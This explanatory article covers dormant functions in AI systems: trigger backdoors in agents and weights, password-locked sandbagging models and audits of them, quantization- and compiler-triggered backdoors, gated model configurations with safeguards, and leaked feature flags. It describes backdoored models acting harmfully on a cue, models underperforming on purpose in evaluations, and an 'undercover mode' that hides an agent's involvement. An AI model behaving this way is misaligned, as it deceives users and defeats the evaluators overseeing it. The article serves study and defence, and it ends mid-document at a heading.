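# Dormant functions in AI systems: capabilities switched on by build, configuration or trigger

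## What a dormant function is and where its switch can sit

A dormant function is something an AI system can do but does not do until a particular condition holds. The condition may be an option chosen when the software was built, an access setting on a customer's account, a change at deployment, or a cue in the text the system reads. Programmers have shipped software with such switches for decades, mostly for routine reasons. The switches matter more in AI because companies and governments rely heavily on tests to decide whether a system is safe to use, and a test run while a function is off may give the same result as it would for a system without the function.

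Two copies of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as answering email and paying bills, could give the same answers in a buyer's tests even if one of them also transfers money to a stranger whenever a certain cue appears in its input. Agents like this exist in the laboratory. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a study of how to clean such agents, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) altered the small open model Qwen3-8B so that it took a harmful action when a chosen cue appeared. It took the action in about 100% of cases with the cue and about 0% without it. On ordinary tasks, the altered agent could perform about as well as the original, which completed 50 to 69% of them depending on the test suite, so a buyer whose tests left out the cue would have had little reason to prefer one copy to the other.

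### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. (A saved copy of the weights is a checkpoint.) Engineers call everything in the agent apart from the weights the scaffold or harness, and it is mostly ordinary software. *SIA* (2026) divides a simple agent into the model, a system prompt and code. The system prompt is fixed text that precedes every request and frames the task. The code carries out the model's requests to use tools and then extracts its answer. Larger agents have more parts, and the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) includes memory that lasts between sessions and runtime safeguards, which check the agent's actions and can block or undo them.

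The switch for a dormant function can sit in the model's weights, where training can tie a behaviour to a cue. A note in memory can change what an agent does when a certain subject comes up, a tool may work only for accounts with a certain permission, and a provider can lift a safeguard for selected customers. System prompts can also contain switches, which are often harmless. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that assembles its system prompt from separate sections at start-up and loads a section only if a condition holds on the machine where it is running. Two people who install the same program can therefore end up with agents that follow different instructions. The word "configuration" covers all such choices around a model, from build options to safeguards.

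Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, asks analysts always to state where the switch is, because the same harmful action can come from the weights, stored memory or a plug-in, and each calls for different evidence and a different repair. In the paper's formal definition, the agent follows one policy when T(x, e, m, h) = 1 and another when T(x, e, m, h) = 0. Here T is the condition, x is the conversation, e is the environment (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), m is memory and h is the state of the harness. Someone who tests a model by typing into a chat window varies only x, so a condition that depends on e, m or h may never be met, however many questions the tester types.

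The harness also limits the damage a model can do. As Matsuoka points out, an agent without permission to delete protected files cannot delete them on its own, whatever its weights encode, and a model on an isolated machine cannot send data out. The whole agent should therefore be evaluated, but few developers publish results at that level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of widely deployed agents, found that nearly all of them rely on three families of models and that only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. For the others, readers must rely on whatever the underlying model's developer has published, which does not cover the prompts, tools and memory that distinguish one agent from another.

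### Absent, turned off, or waiting for a condition

A function can exist in the source code but be absent from the shipped version. A developer who writes one program for both Windows and Mac can mark certain lines as Mac-only. The compiler, which turns source code into a file a computer can run, then leaves those lines out of the Windows build. No setting on a Windows machine can turn the function on, because the file does not contain it.

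Other functions are present but turned off. Developers often do this with a feature flag, a software switch that enables a function for only some users or builds. A company can do much the same with a whole model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, had the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but an outsider who tested it on hacking tasks might partly have been testing Opus 4.8, and could have concluded that the underlying model lacked an ability that Mythos customers were using at the time. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions also share one underlying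 model, and organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

Other functions are present and turn on under a condition that the user does not know. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example. A language model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A tampered version does the same, except when a certain short phrase comes before the question, in which case it agrees with the user's mistake. This is a backdoor, a dormant function that someone planted on purpose and hid from the system's users. The input or condition that switches it on is the trigger.

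Microsoft notes in a February 2026 post about a backdoor scanner that a language model consists of weights and code, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against tampered code, which is a familiar problem. A backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code for them to find, because the model has in effect learned a rule of the form "if this phrase appears, do that".

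In ordinary code, an engineer with the source and the build settings can usually work out which of these states a function is in. This is harder with model weights. A developer who tries to make a model unlearn a dangerous skill may only suppress it, and would then describe the skill as absent when it was only off. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) lists shallow unlearning among the ways a model could come to hide its abilities by accident. Sometimes there is also no technical difference between a function that is turned off and one that waits for an unknown condition. If a company documents a flag internally but never mentions it to an outside auditor, the flag is an unknown condition for that auditor.

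Instructions in a web page can hijack a sound agent as it reads them. This related problem does not count as a dormant function, because the harmful policy comes from the text and was not already in the agent.

### What "indistinguishable" depends on

Whether two systems look the same depends on what the examiner can do. An examiner who can only run a fixed set of tests cannot tell the systems apart if their results match, and learns nothing about how they behave on other inputs.

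An examiner has black-box access if they can send any input and read the outputs but cannot look inside the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. With unlimited time, such an examiner could find any trigger that consists of an input, but the search can be very long. The model in Khilar's example has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a four-token trigger, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length. Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token from it is enough, which makes the search somewhat easier.

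Black-box access also varies in quality. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a company can give evaluators a version of the model that does not refuse requests and has its filters disabled. This would expose a function that only the safeguards hold back. They also count information and time as kinds of access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, two outside evaluators, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

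White-box access means that the examiner can also read the weights and the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues place a grey-box level in between, where the examiner sees some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. Some methods require the model's files. Microsoft's scanner, for example, cannot examine a model that a company offers only through an online interface.

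An examiner can learn more from a model's weights by comparing them with those of a reference model, a copy known to be unaltered. Khilar subtracts the reference weights from the suspect model's weights, which leaves exactly the changes made by later training. These changes do not prove tampering, because legitimate training also changes the weights. To establish what normal changes look like, Khilar uses a handful of clean models that started from the same reference.

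Examiners have the most power when they can retrain the model. Taylor and colleagues tested how much retraining helps in a contest to detect sandbagging, which means performing below one's true ability in an evaluation. One team prepared five models. Two were password-locked, meaning they were trained to do badly on some tasks unless the input contained a chosen string. The other three were honest but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The examiners first spent 160 person-hours on tests, prompts and readings of internal activity, and could compare the five models with a weaker one they knew to be honest. They misjudged four of the five. After another 80 person-hours, in which they were allowed to train the models, they still misjudged three.

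Training on a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore both password-locked models to full performance. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Drawing out what a model can do, which researchers call elicitation, was easier than detecting which models were sandbagging. The contest involved one team of examiners and very few models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag for other reasons.

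### Activation, leakage, detection and false alarms

Two of the basic measures describe a single system. The activation rate is the share of cases in which the function runs when its condition holds; papers on backdoors usually call it the attack success rate. Leakage is the share of cases in which it runs when the condition does not hold. Huang and colleagues write them as P(S | T⁺) and P(S | T⁻), where S means the harmful action succeeded and T⁺ and T⁻ mark inputs with and without the trigger. A well-hidden backdoor has an activation rate near 100%, leakage near zero and normal performance on everything else. In Khilar's models, accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 0.88.

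Low leakage makes a dormant function hard to find through routine testing. Suppose a fraction q of test inputs meets the condition, the activation rate is a, and there is no leakage. The chance that n independent tests all miss the function is (1 − qa)ⁿ. If one input in a million meets the condition and the function then always runs, 10,000 tests will miss it 99% of the time.

The other two measures describe how a detection method performs across many models. The detection rate is the share of models with a hidden function that the method catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. In the first phase of the sandbagging contest, the examiners caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. Results for backdoor scanners look much better. Khilar cites an earlier method that caught 36 of 41 backdoored models, or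 88%, with no false positives.

However, a test that finds no false positives may have included too few clean models to show that the rate is low. In one of Khilar's own experiments, the improved method flagged none of six clean models, where a cruder version had flagged two, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 39%. Even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real finds when backdoors are rare. In a hypothetical public collection of 100,000 models, 100 of which have a backdoor, a scanner that catches 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would produce 88 real finds and 999 false alarms.

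### Planted, disclosed or accidental

The backdoors of Huang and Khilar were planted deliberately. Anthropic's two versions of one model are an example of disclosed gating, because the company chose the condition and told the public about it. A dormant function can also arise unintentionally.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless, and the training included no bad advice about boredom or making money. They then asked the model general questions and counted the misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers. None were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The rate rose from 0% to 4.3% when a question about making money quickly mentioned the maritime industry, and from 0% to 1.4% when the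 dinner party in another question served seafood.

These activation rates are low, so a tester might have to ask the right question dozens of times to see the behavior. The researchers included the poisonous recipes on purpose, so the experiment shows how such a switch can arise but doesn't estimate how many commercial models have one. Dubiński and colleagues argue that the conditions for this are common, since any bad examples that slip into real training data are mixed with a much larger amount of good data.

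Behaviour alone rarely shows which of these origins a function has. An attacker, a product decision or careless data could each produce the same activation and leakage rates, so telling them apart usually requires records of who changed what.

Researchers and engineers disagree about what an evaluator should do in this situation. Their main views are these:

- Switched-off functions, such as the feature flags in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, are ordinary engineering.
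- An evaluator can judge only the configuration that people will actually run, since even quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, can act as a switch.
- Ordinary testing and safety training miss hidden triggers.
- Some hidden functions escape every practical test, in a sense that cryptographers have made precise.
- Planted functions leave marks that inspection can find.
- Evaluators should draw hidden capabilities out, whether or not they can detect which models have them.
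- Whoever relies on a system must verify its build and its origin.

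## The view that switched-off functions are ordinary engineering

Software companies usually keep one body of code for all kinds of customers, so that they need to fix each fault only once, and use switches to decide what each version does. An engineer can add a half-finished feature to the shared code and let colleagues try it in an internal version without exposing customers to it. When the feature is ready, the company can turn it on for a few users, watch for failures and turn it off again if something breaks. People who see dormant functions this way expect to find them in any large AI product, and don't treat them as evidence of concealment.

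Another argument for switches is safety. A model good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. A developer that cannot treat the two groups differently has to give the model to both or withhold it from both. In April 2026 Anthropic let only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers use such a model, Claude Mythos Preview. It released a model of this kind to the general public in June, once it judged that its safeguards could restrict the dangerous skills.

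### Flags that remove code and flags that leave it in

On 31 March 2026 developers noticed that a routine update of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had exposed the program's source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, a debugging file in the public package pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's own cloud storage. The company said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and blamed the leak on "human error, not a security breach". Anthropic withdrew the package, but *Inside Claude Code*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that developers had already made more than 40,000 copies.

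The source contained switches for many functions that customers had never seen. One of them, KAIROS, was an always-on background mode. The agent would wake at intervals, check whether the user was looking at the terminal and, if not, carry on with waiting tasks. A related part would merge duplicates and remove contradictions in the agent's memory. An agent that acts unattended needs different safety tests from one that waits for instructions, so it matters whether the public version of Claude Code could do this.

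It could not, because of the way a build-time flag works:

1. The programmer puts the feature inside a condition: if this flag is on, load the feature's files and start it.
2. A build tool combines the source files into the package that customers install. The company gives the tool a value for each flag, such as "true" for the employees' version and "false" for the public one.
3. The tool writes that value into the code in place of the flag, so in the public version the condition becomes "if false".
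4. Such a condition can never hold, so the tool deletes everything inside it, along with any files that only the deleted part used. Programmers call this dead-code elimination.

Two technical write-ups, *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* and *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight*, both describe KAIROS as controlled by a build-time flag. The public program therefore lacked the code for the mode, as a Windows build lacks Mac-only code, and no account setting, message from Anthropic's servers or prompt could have started it. Outsiders learned of KAIROS only because they saw the pre-build source code.

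If a flag compiles to "false", the code behind it does not reach the customer. Early coverage was unclear about this. Dominguez (2026) described the unreleased features as compiled code behind flags that compile to "false", which makes them sound ready to be switched on.

Published counts of the flags also differ. Dominguez counts 44 features that were fully built but had not shipped, while both technical write-ups count 89 build-time flags. The counts probably differ because Dominguez counted finished features and the write-ups counted every switch. The larger figure includes minor switches, such as two that record which version of a standard software library a machine uses, and 42 of the 89 appear only once or twice in the source. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* notes that many of the flags may belong to prototypes, experiments or abandoned ideas, so neither figure is a forecast of new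 products.

Claude Code also has flags that Anthropic sets from a server. The customer's copy already contains the finished code for the functions these flags control. When the program runs, it fetches the flag's current value from the server, stores it locally and runs the function only if the value is "on". Anthropic can change the value later without sending out a new version. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* counts more than 500 such flags, including an emergency off-switch for teams of cooperating agents. Other checks depend on the customer's subscription or on whether the user has an Anthropic employee's login.

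A function behind a server flag is fully dormant. An examiner who downloads the package can establish that a build-time feature is missing, although the build tool scrambles the code and makes it slow to read. With a server flag, the examiner can at best establish that the function exists, but not who has it now or will have it next week. KAIROS had both kinds of switch, since a server flag controlled its scheduled runs even in versions that included the code.

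### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were two versions of one model with different classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests for signs of misuse. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train another), the request went to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

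Anthropic accepted many false alarms to release the model quickly. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. The company also planned a version for biomedical researchers that would drop the biology safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones, which would make at least three configurations of one set of weights.

The next pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two, a report on the company's own tests, describes them as configurations "sharing identical model weights". Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities, runs on Mythos 5.1, the less restricted of the two. Every Enterprise customer can use the tool, so these customers can get the model's findings even if they cannot send it requests directly.

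The system card shows how much the safeguards can change a result. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks for agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the gap is about twice its standard error, and chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, quotes a footnote from Anthropic's launch page that attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The benchmark emphasises subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs, so the safeguards seem to have interfered with work they were not meant to restrict. The footnote also suggests that Anthropic has since refined the safeguards, in which case 55.8% may understate the performance customers now get.

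The substitute model can also affect safety scores. Paddo reports figures from the card's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In one coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests addressed to Fable 5.1, and no attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself. In a test where the agent operated a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks ran on a substitute model. These results largely reflect an older model's resistance to attack rather than Fable's own.

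In June, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the two had identical weights. For version 5.1, it tested this by running about 720 simulated scenarios with the safeguards on. Fable did slightly worse than Mythos on several measures because a less well-aligned model took over some conversations, which Anthropic's earlier reasoning had not accounted for. The differences were small, and the substitute model was also less capable of helping with anything dangerous.

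### A score belongs to a configuration

Even a precise product name does not settle what an evaluator measured. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on in several benchmarks, but an intervention had different consequences in each:

| Benchmark | What happened when a safeguard stepped in |
|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | The task scored zero |
| OfficeQA (questions about financial documents) | Opus 5 took over biology requests and Opus 4.8 took over cybersecurity requests |
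| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Opus 5 took over |
| Toolathlon Verified (office and web tools) | Opus 4.8 took over in 11 runs; four other runs ended and counted as failures |

The name "Mythos 5.1" is not exact either. The card's introduction describes it as having "more permissive safeguards", a later passage describes it as having none, and in the 720 scenarios it ran with every classifier except those for cybersecurity. Anthropic does state which of the two products it used in each test, and readers could not have noticed these differences without that information.

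Safeguards can affect rankings. On Toolathlon, Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, behind the older Mythos 5 at 79.3% and Opus 5 at 80.6%. Anthropic had tested the older models without safeguards. Safeguards affected 15 of Fable's 324 runs, or 4.6%. If Fable would have succeeded in all 15 without them but got credit for none, they lowered its score by 4.6 points, more than the gap between it and either older model. The scores therefore do not show whether the newer model is worse at these tasks.

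*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another article in The Batch, describes how outside testers met the same problem in June, with less information, when they ran Fable 5. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 automatically took over flagged questions, and the program recorded the change in a separate log, not in the answer. A tester who read only the answers would have credited them all to Fable. Through the interface that most testers used, a flagged question produced a refusal, and the tester had to decide whether to send the question to Opus 4.8 or count the refusal as a failure.

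That decision could determine the result. Vals AI, a testing company, published scores both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. When refusals counted as failures, it came 94th with 55.56%. Vals AI's overall index hardly changed (75.14% against 74.92%), so a buyer who looked only at that figure would have missed the difference.

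Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions was a poor guide for these testers. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks in a composite index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and the safeguards stopped about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Benchmarks contain far more advanced science and technical work than ordinary conversations do, and a share of tasks isn't directly comparable to a share of sessions.

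Safeguards can also change while the product's name stays the same. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after its launch, and when the model returned in July, many users thought it had become less capable. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a retest by Mercor, the company that runs the APEX benchmarks. Fable's score on APEX-SWE, which covers software engineering, had fallen by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks in diagnosing faults from the records of running software, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. Tasks in connecting software systems lost only two points, and the score on a separate benchmark of professional office work barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

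Mercor attributes the drop to a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless debugging requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. This fits the pattern of scores, since a general decline in the model should have lowered the others too. Paddo recalls that a rerun of another benchmark, BridgeBench, led to the same conclusion. But Mercor does not say how many tasks Opus 4.8 answered. The June score was about 65%, against 45.3% for Opus 4.8 alone, so if the diverted tasks were typical, about half of all tasks must have gone to Opus 4.8. A smaller share would be enough if the classifier mostly flagged tasks that Opus 4.8 does badly on. Checking the test logs could settle whether the classifier caused the drop.

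### Switches that the user cannot see

The main objection to the engineering view is that users must trust switches they cannot check. A test of Fable 5 that ran into Opus 4.8 at least left a notice, a refusal or a log entry, but Anthropic had decided to leave no sign for one kind of request.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the original 319-page system card contained a paragraph about requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit the quality of its answers in a way "not visible to the user". The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, someone who sent 1,000 typical requests would have a 74% chance of never encountering the restriction, and might not recognise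 it if they did. An evaluator testing whether the model could speed up AI research could have recorded a falsely low score, much as with a password-locked model.

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the loss of access "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. According to details the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and developers who used the model through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic then revised the system card to match.

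Anthropic kept the safeguard secret because people can probe one they can see, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, and the company said that building it takes time. Disclosure has this drawback for any switch that protects against misuse. That does not justify hiding the effect from an honest customer, who may pay for a weakened answer and build on it. The drawback also proved bearable, since Anthropic agreed to switch to visible safeguards within a day of the first complaints.

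Defenders of gating reply that documentation is the remedy for secret switches, and the Fable case partly supports them. Critics knew about the covert limit because Anthropic had described it in the card, and the company changed it because they complained. But the card disclosed only that the restriction existed, so a user who got a weak answer couldn't tell whether the restriction had caused it. Useful disclosure therefore has to include both a general description and a notice each time the switch operates. Disclosure also can't satisfy people who object to the restriction itself. Willison, for example, welcomed the new notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

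Documentation written for customers may not reach other people whom a function affects. The Claude Code source included an "undercover mode", which *Inside Claude Code* describes as a way for the agent to contribute to public software projects without leaving a sign of its involvement. The volunteers who maintain those projects might reasonably want to know about this, but most would have no reason to read Anthropic's documents. Documentation also doesn't help when the developer is the attacker, as in the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, where malicious code entered a widely used compression tool only when the build met certain conditions.

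Outsiders can check some of a developer's statements but not others. They can examine a downloaded copy of Claude Code for a feature the build should have removed, and they can count the refusals and notices in their own tests of Fable. They cannot see a server flag change or confirm that Fable and Mythos have identical weights, because Anthropic does not release the weights. Goldman notes that developers complained earlier in 2026 about changes Anthropic had quietly made to Claude Code, which they thought made it perform worse. For switches of this kind, users depend on the company to publish each change and on evaluators to record the date, the safeguards and the substitute model with every score.

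## The view that only the deployed configuration can be judged

A score reported with its date, safeguards and substitute model can still mislead if the tested model differed in form from the released one. Between testing and release, engineers often store the weights with fewer digits, translate the model into code for a particular chip, or train it further for one customer's task. They usually treat these steps as neutral, but some security researchers argue that each step produces a new system and can itself switch on a dormant function. In their view, a safety result is therefore valid only if the test used the form that people run.

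The engineers' assumption is reasonable on average, but the dispute is about what average scores may not show. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) ran a standard test of tool use on two unaltered Qwen3.5 models at full precision and after quantization. The scores stayed close, and one quantized model beat its full-precision version on part of the test.

### How rounding merges different models

A language model typically stores each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization moves every weight to the nearest point on a coarser grid, which saves memory. The simplest version follows the formula

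ŵ = s × round(w/s)

where w is the original weight, s is the distance between grid points and ŵ is the value the quantized model keeps. Suppose s is 0.2. A weight of 0.31 gives 0.31/0.2 = 1.55, which rounds to 2, so the model keeps 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A weight of 0.49 gives 2.45, which also rounds to 2 and also becomes 0.4. The same happens to every weight between 0.3 and 0.5. Two models that differ only within such intervals are different models before quantization and the same model after it.

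An 8-bit format has 256 possible values and a 4-bit format has 16. Over the same range, the 4-bit steps are about 16 times as wide, so many more source models round to the same deployed model. Common formats are more elaborate (some space the values unevenly, others keep unusually large weights at higher precision), but they all map multiple source models to one deployed model.

In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove that two source models with the same quantized version can behave differently at full precision. They define the group of source models that share M's quantized version as E(M) = {M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M)}, where Q is the quantization method. Their proof uses one weight that affects the model's output on some input. That weight can move within its quantization interval, say from 0.31 to 0.49, without changing the quantized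 model. The full-precision output changes smoothly as the weight moves, so two values in the interval give different outputs.

If two source models behave differently but have the same quantized version, that version cannot behave like both. An inspector who approves one of the source models without testing the quantized version does not know whether the deployed model will behave like that one, the other, or neither.

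The theorem guarantees only that some difference exists on some input, and the difference could be too small to matter. Experiments are needed to determine whether it can be large and harmful.

### Translation models that confuse friend and enemy

Dardini and colleagues altered two public translation models so that the models would mistranslate certain military terms only after quantization. They had the models translate 1,000 synthetic radio messages from English into Ukrainian and counted how often "enemy" came out as "ally" or "ally" as "enemy". They also measured general translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference text.

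| Model | Version | Friend-foe terms inverted | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Full precision | 0% | 22.87 |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| NLLB-200 | 4-bit | 82.27% | 17.17 |
| M2M100 | Full precision | 0% | 33.42 |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| M2M100 | 4-bit | 85.02% | 31.30 |

An inspector checking the source version for this exact fault would have found nothing. The quantized versions got most of the terms wrong without a trigger phrase.

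A stricter check of general quality might still have raised suspicion. Dardini and colleagues say that the altered models lost 5 to 6 BLEU points, enough for a demanding buyer to notice. They say this loss occurs at full precision, but their results table shows a loss of 2 to 6 points between the full-precision and quantized versions. An inspector could detect a loss at full precision by testing that version alone, but would have to test both versions to detect a loss from quantization.

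The hidden behaviour often vanished when the researchers prepared a model for one 8-bit format and then quantized it another way. M2M100 inverted 86% of the terms in the intended format and only 5 to 6% in three 4-bit formats. NLLB-200 inverted 84% in the intended format, about 5% in two of the 4-bit formats and 46% in the third. In a second experiment, quantization shifted the political slant of two small language models' summaries, and the slant disappeared or nearly disappeared in the other formats. An attacker who cannot predict the buyer's format may therefore fail, and a buyer gains some protection by choosing an unusual one.

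These are small experiments on four models of about a billion weights each, and each figure comes from a single run. The military messages came from templates, which may have made the fault easier to learn. NLLB-200's rate in the same 8-bit format was 56% in one experiment and 84% in another, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But the rate at full precision was zero, and that difference is much too large to be noise.

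Liu and Yan show that fragility is not a dependable defence. They studied agents whose hidden behaviour, a harmful tool call or a biased recommendation, required both quantization and a cue in the input. Across six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, the behaviour never appeared at full precision. In the worst of three quantized formats for each model, it appeared in 76 to 100% of the cases with the cue. The worst format varied from model to model. In a smaller test of two other quantization methods, the rate was 87% with one and zero with the other.

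In one demonstration, Liu and Yan ran the same stored file on two servers. The server that loaded it at 16 bits behaved like a clean agent, while the one that loaded it at 4 bits took the harmful action on every probe. A digital signature on the file would have matched on both servers. Popular software offers 4-bit loading as a single option, so whoever turns it on may be a technician trying to save memory.

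### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

Quantization can also act as a switch unintentionally. Developers sometimes use unlearning, further training that aims to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model. To preserve the model's other knowledge, unlearning usually changes the weights very little. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that if the original weight and the adjusted weight lie in the same rounding interval, quantization erases the adjustment. In the example above, unlearning might move a weight from 0.31 to 0.35, but the quantized model would store 0.4 either way. If this happens to most of the weights, the quantized model is nearly the same as the model before unlearning.

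Whether the changes survive depends largely on the width of the steps. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), 8-bit steps are often fine enough to preserve the changes, while 4-bit steps tend to erase them. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 4-bit quantization restored up to 83% of the removed knowledge, and criticizes researchers for still usually testing unlearning at full precision, immediately after training.

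The failure is not inevitable, and its size varies a good deal, which researchers could learn only by testing the quantized models. In its own tests, *Forgetting That Sticks* found much smaller recoveries, of 0.06 to 0.07, for the common methods it examined. Newer methods hold up better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent return of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models became somewhat worse in general. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a more mixed result. On one of its four measures of remembered material, the score rose from about 19 to 29 after 4-bit quantization, but this was still below the 35 of a quantized model that had never trained on the material.

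### Compilers and chips

A deep-learning compiler translates a model into fast code for a particular kind of hardware. It keeps the weights' precision but may merge or reorder steps. These changes should be mathematically equivalent, but they can change the result on a computer because it rounds after each operation. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, so adding 0.004 a second time still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

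Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured these deviations in three widely used compilers. The largest were around a millionth, and on 100 random test images per model, the compiled version always chose the same label as the original. They then built models in which such a deviation would switch on a backdoor. The main experiment covered six image classifiers and three unmodified compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Adding the trigger to an image produced the attacker's label no more often than chance before compilation, and 97 to 100% of the time afterward. Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models.

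An inspector who tested the compiled model only on ordinary images would have learned little, since the compiled and uncompiled versions agreed on at least 99.9% of them. The inspector would have had to test the compiled version on images containing the trigger. The choice of compiler could matter too. One model responded to the trigger 99.8% of the time with one compiler on a GPU, but only at the chance rate of about 11% in the five other settings.

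The chip can also change a model's output, even without a compiler. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculation whose exact answer is 1. One Nvidia GPU returned 0.99999994 and another 0.99999905. The researchers altered image classifiers so that a chosen image would get different labels on different GPUs, and succeeded in at least 94% of attempts for every pair of devices that did not compute identically. This switch is much narrower than the others, because it affects only images chosen in advance and the method no longer worked well with more than about four of them. Möller and colleagues also report positive results for the defences they tried.

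### Natural triggers in 31 of 100 public models

Chen and colleagues also asked whether compilation changes models that nobody has tampered with. Using one compiler on a GPU, they compiled 100 of the most downloaded image models from the public repository Hugging Face, including one from Microsoft with more than 220 million downloads. They found what they call natural triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

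A natural trigger relies on a near-tie. An image classifier scores each possible label and chooses the highest. If the top two scores are almost the same, a deviation of a millionth can reverse their order, and the compiled model gives a different answer from the original. The researchers searched by computer for images with such near-ties. They then replaced the less important parts of each image with random values and kept, as the trigger, the part that still flipped the answer at least 80% of the time. The triggers they show are large, though tens of thousands of features in the rest of the image could vary freely.

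These natural triggers are less like planted backdoors than the word "trigger" suggests. A planted trigger is a small pattern that its maker can add to any image to get a chosen label. A natural trigger takes up much of the image and tips the model between two labels that it already scored about equally. Nobody chose the outcome, and ordinary photographs seldom come so close to a tie, as the agreement on random images shows. The survey therefore does not show that 31% of popular models contain a backdoor. It also does not rule out natural triggers in the other 69%, because the search started from only 100 images and covered a single compiler and GPU.

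It does show that even reputable developers can't be expected to make a compiled model fully equivalent to the original. Further training did not remove the near-ties either. After the researchers retrained three smaller models, searches starting from 1,000 images still found between 88 and 126 natural triggers per model. Retraining cut the success rate of the planted backdoors from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, which was still above chance.

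### Customization as the last step

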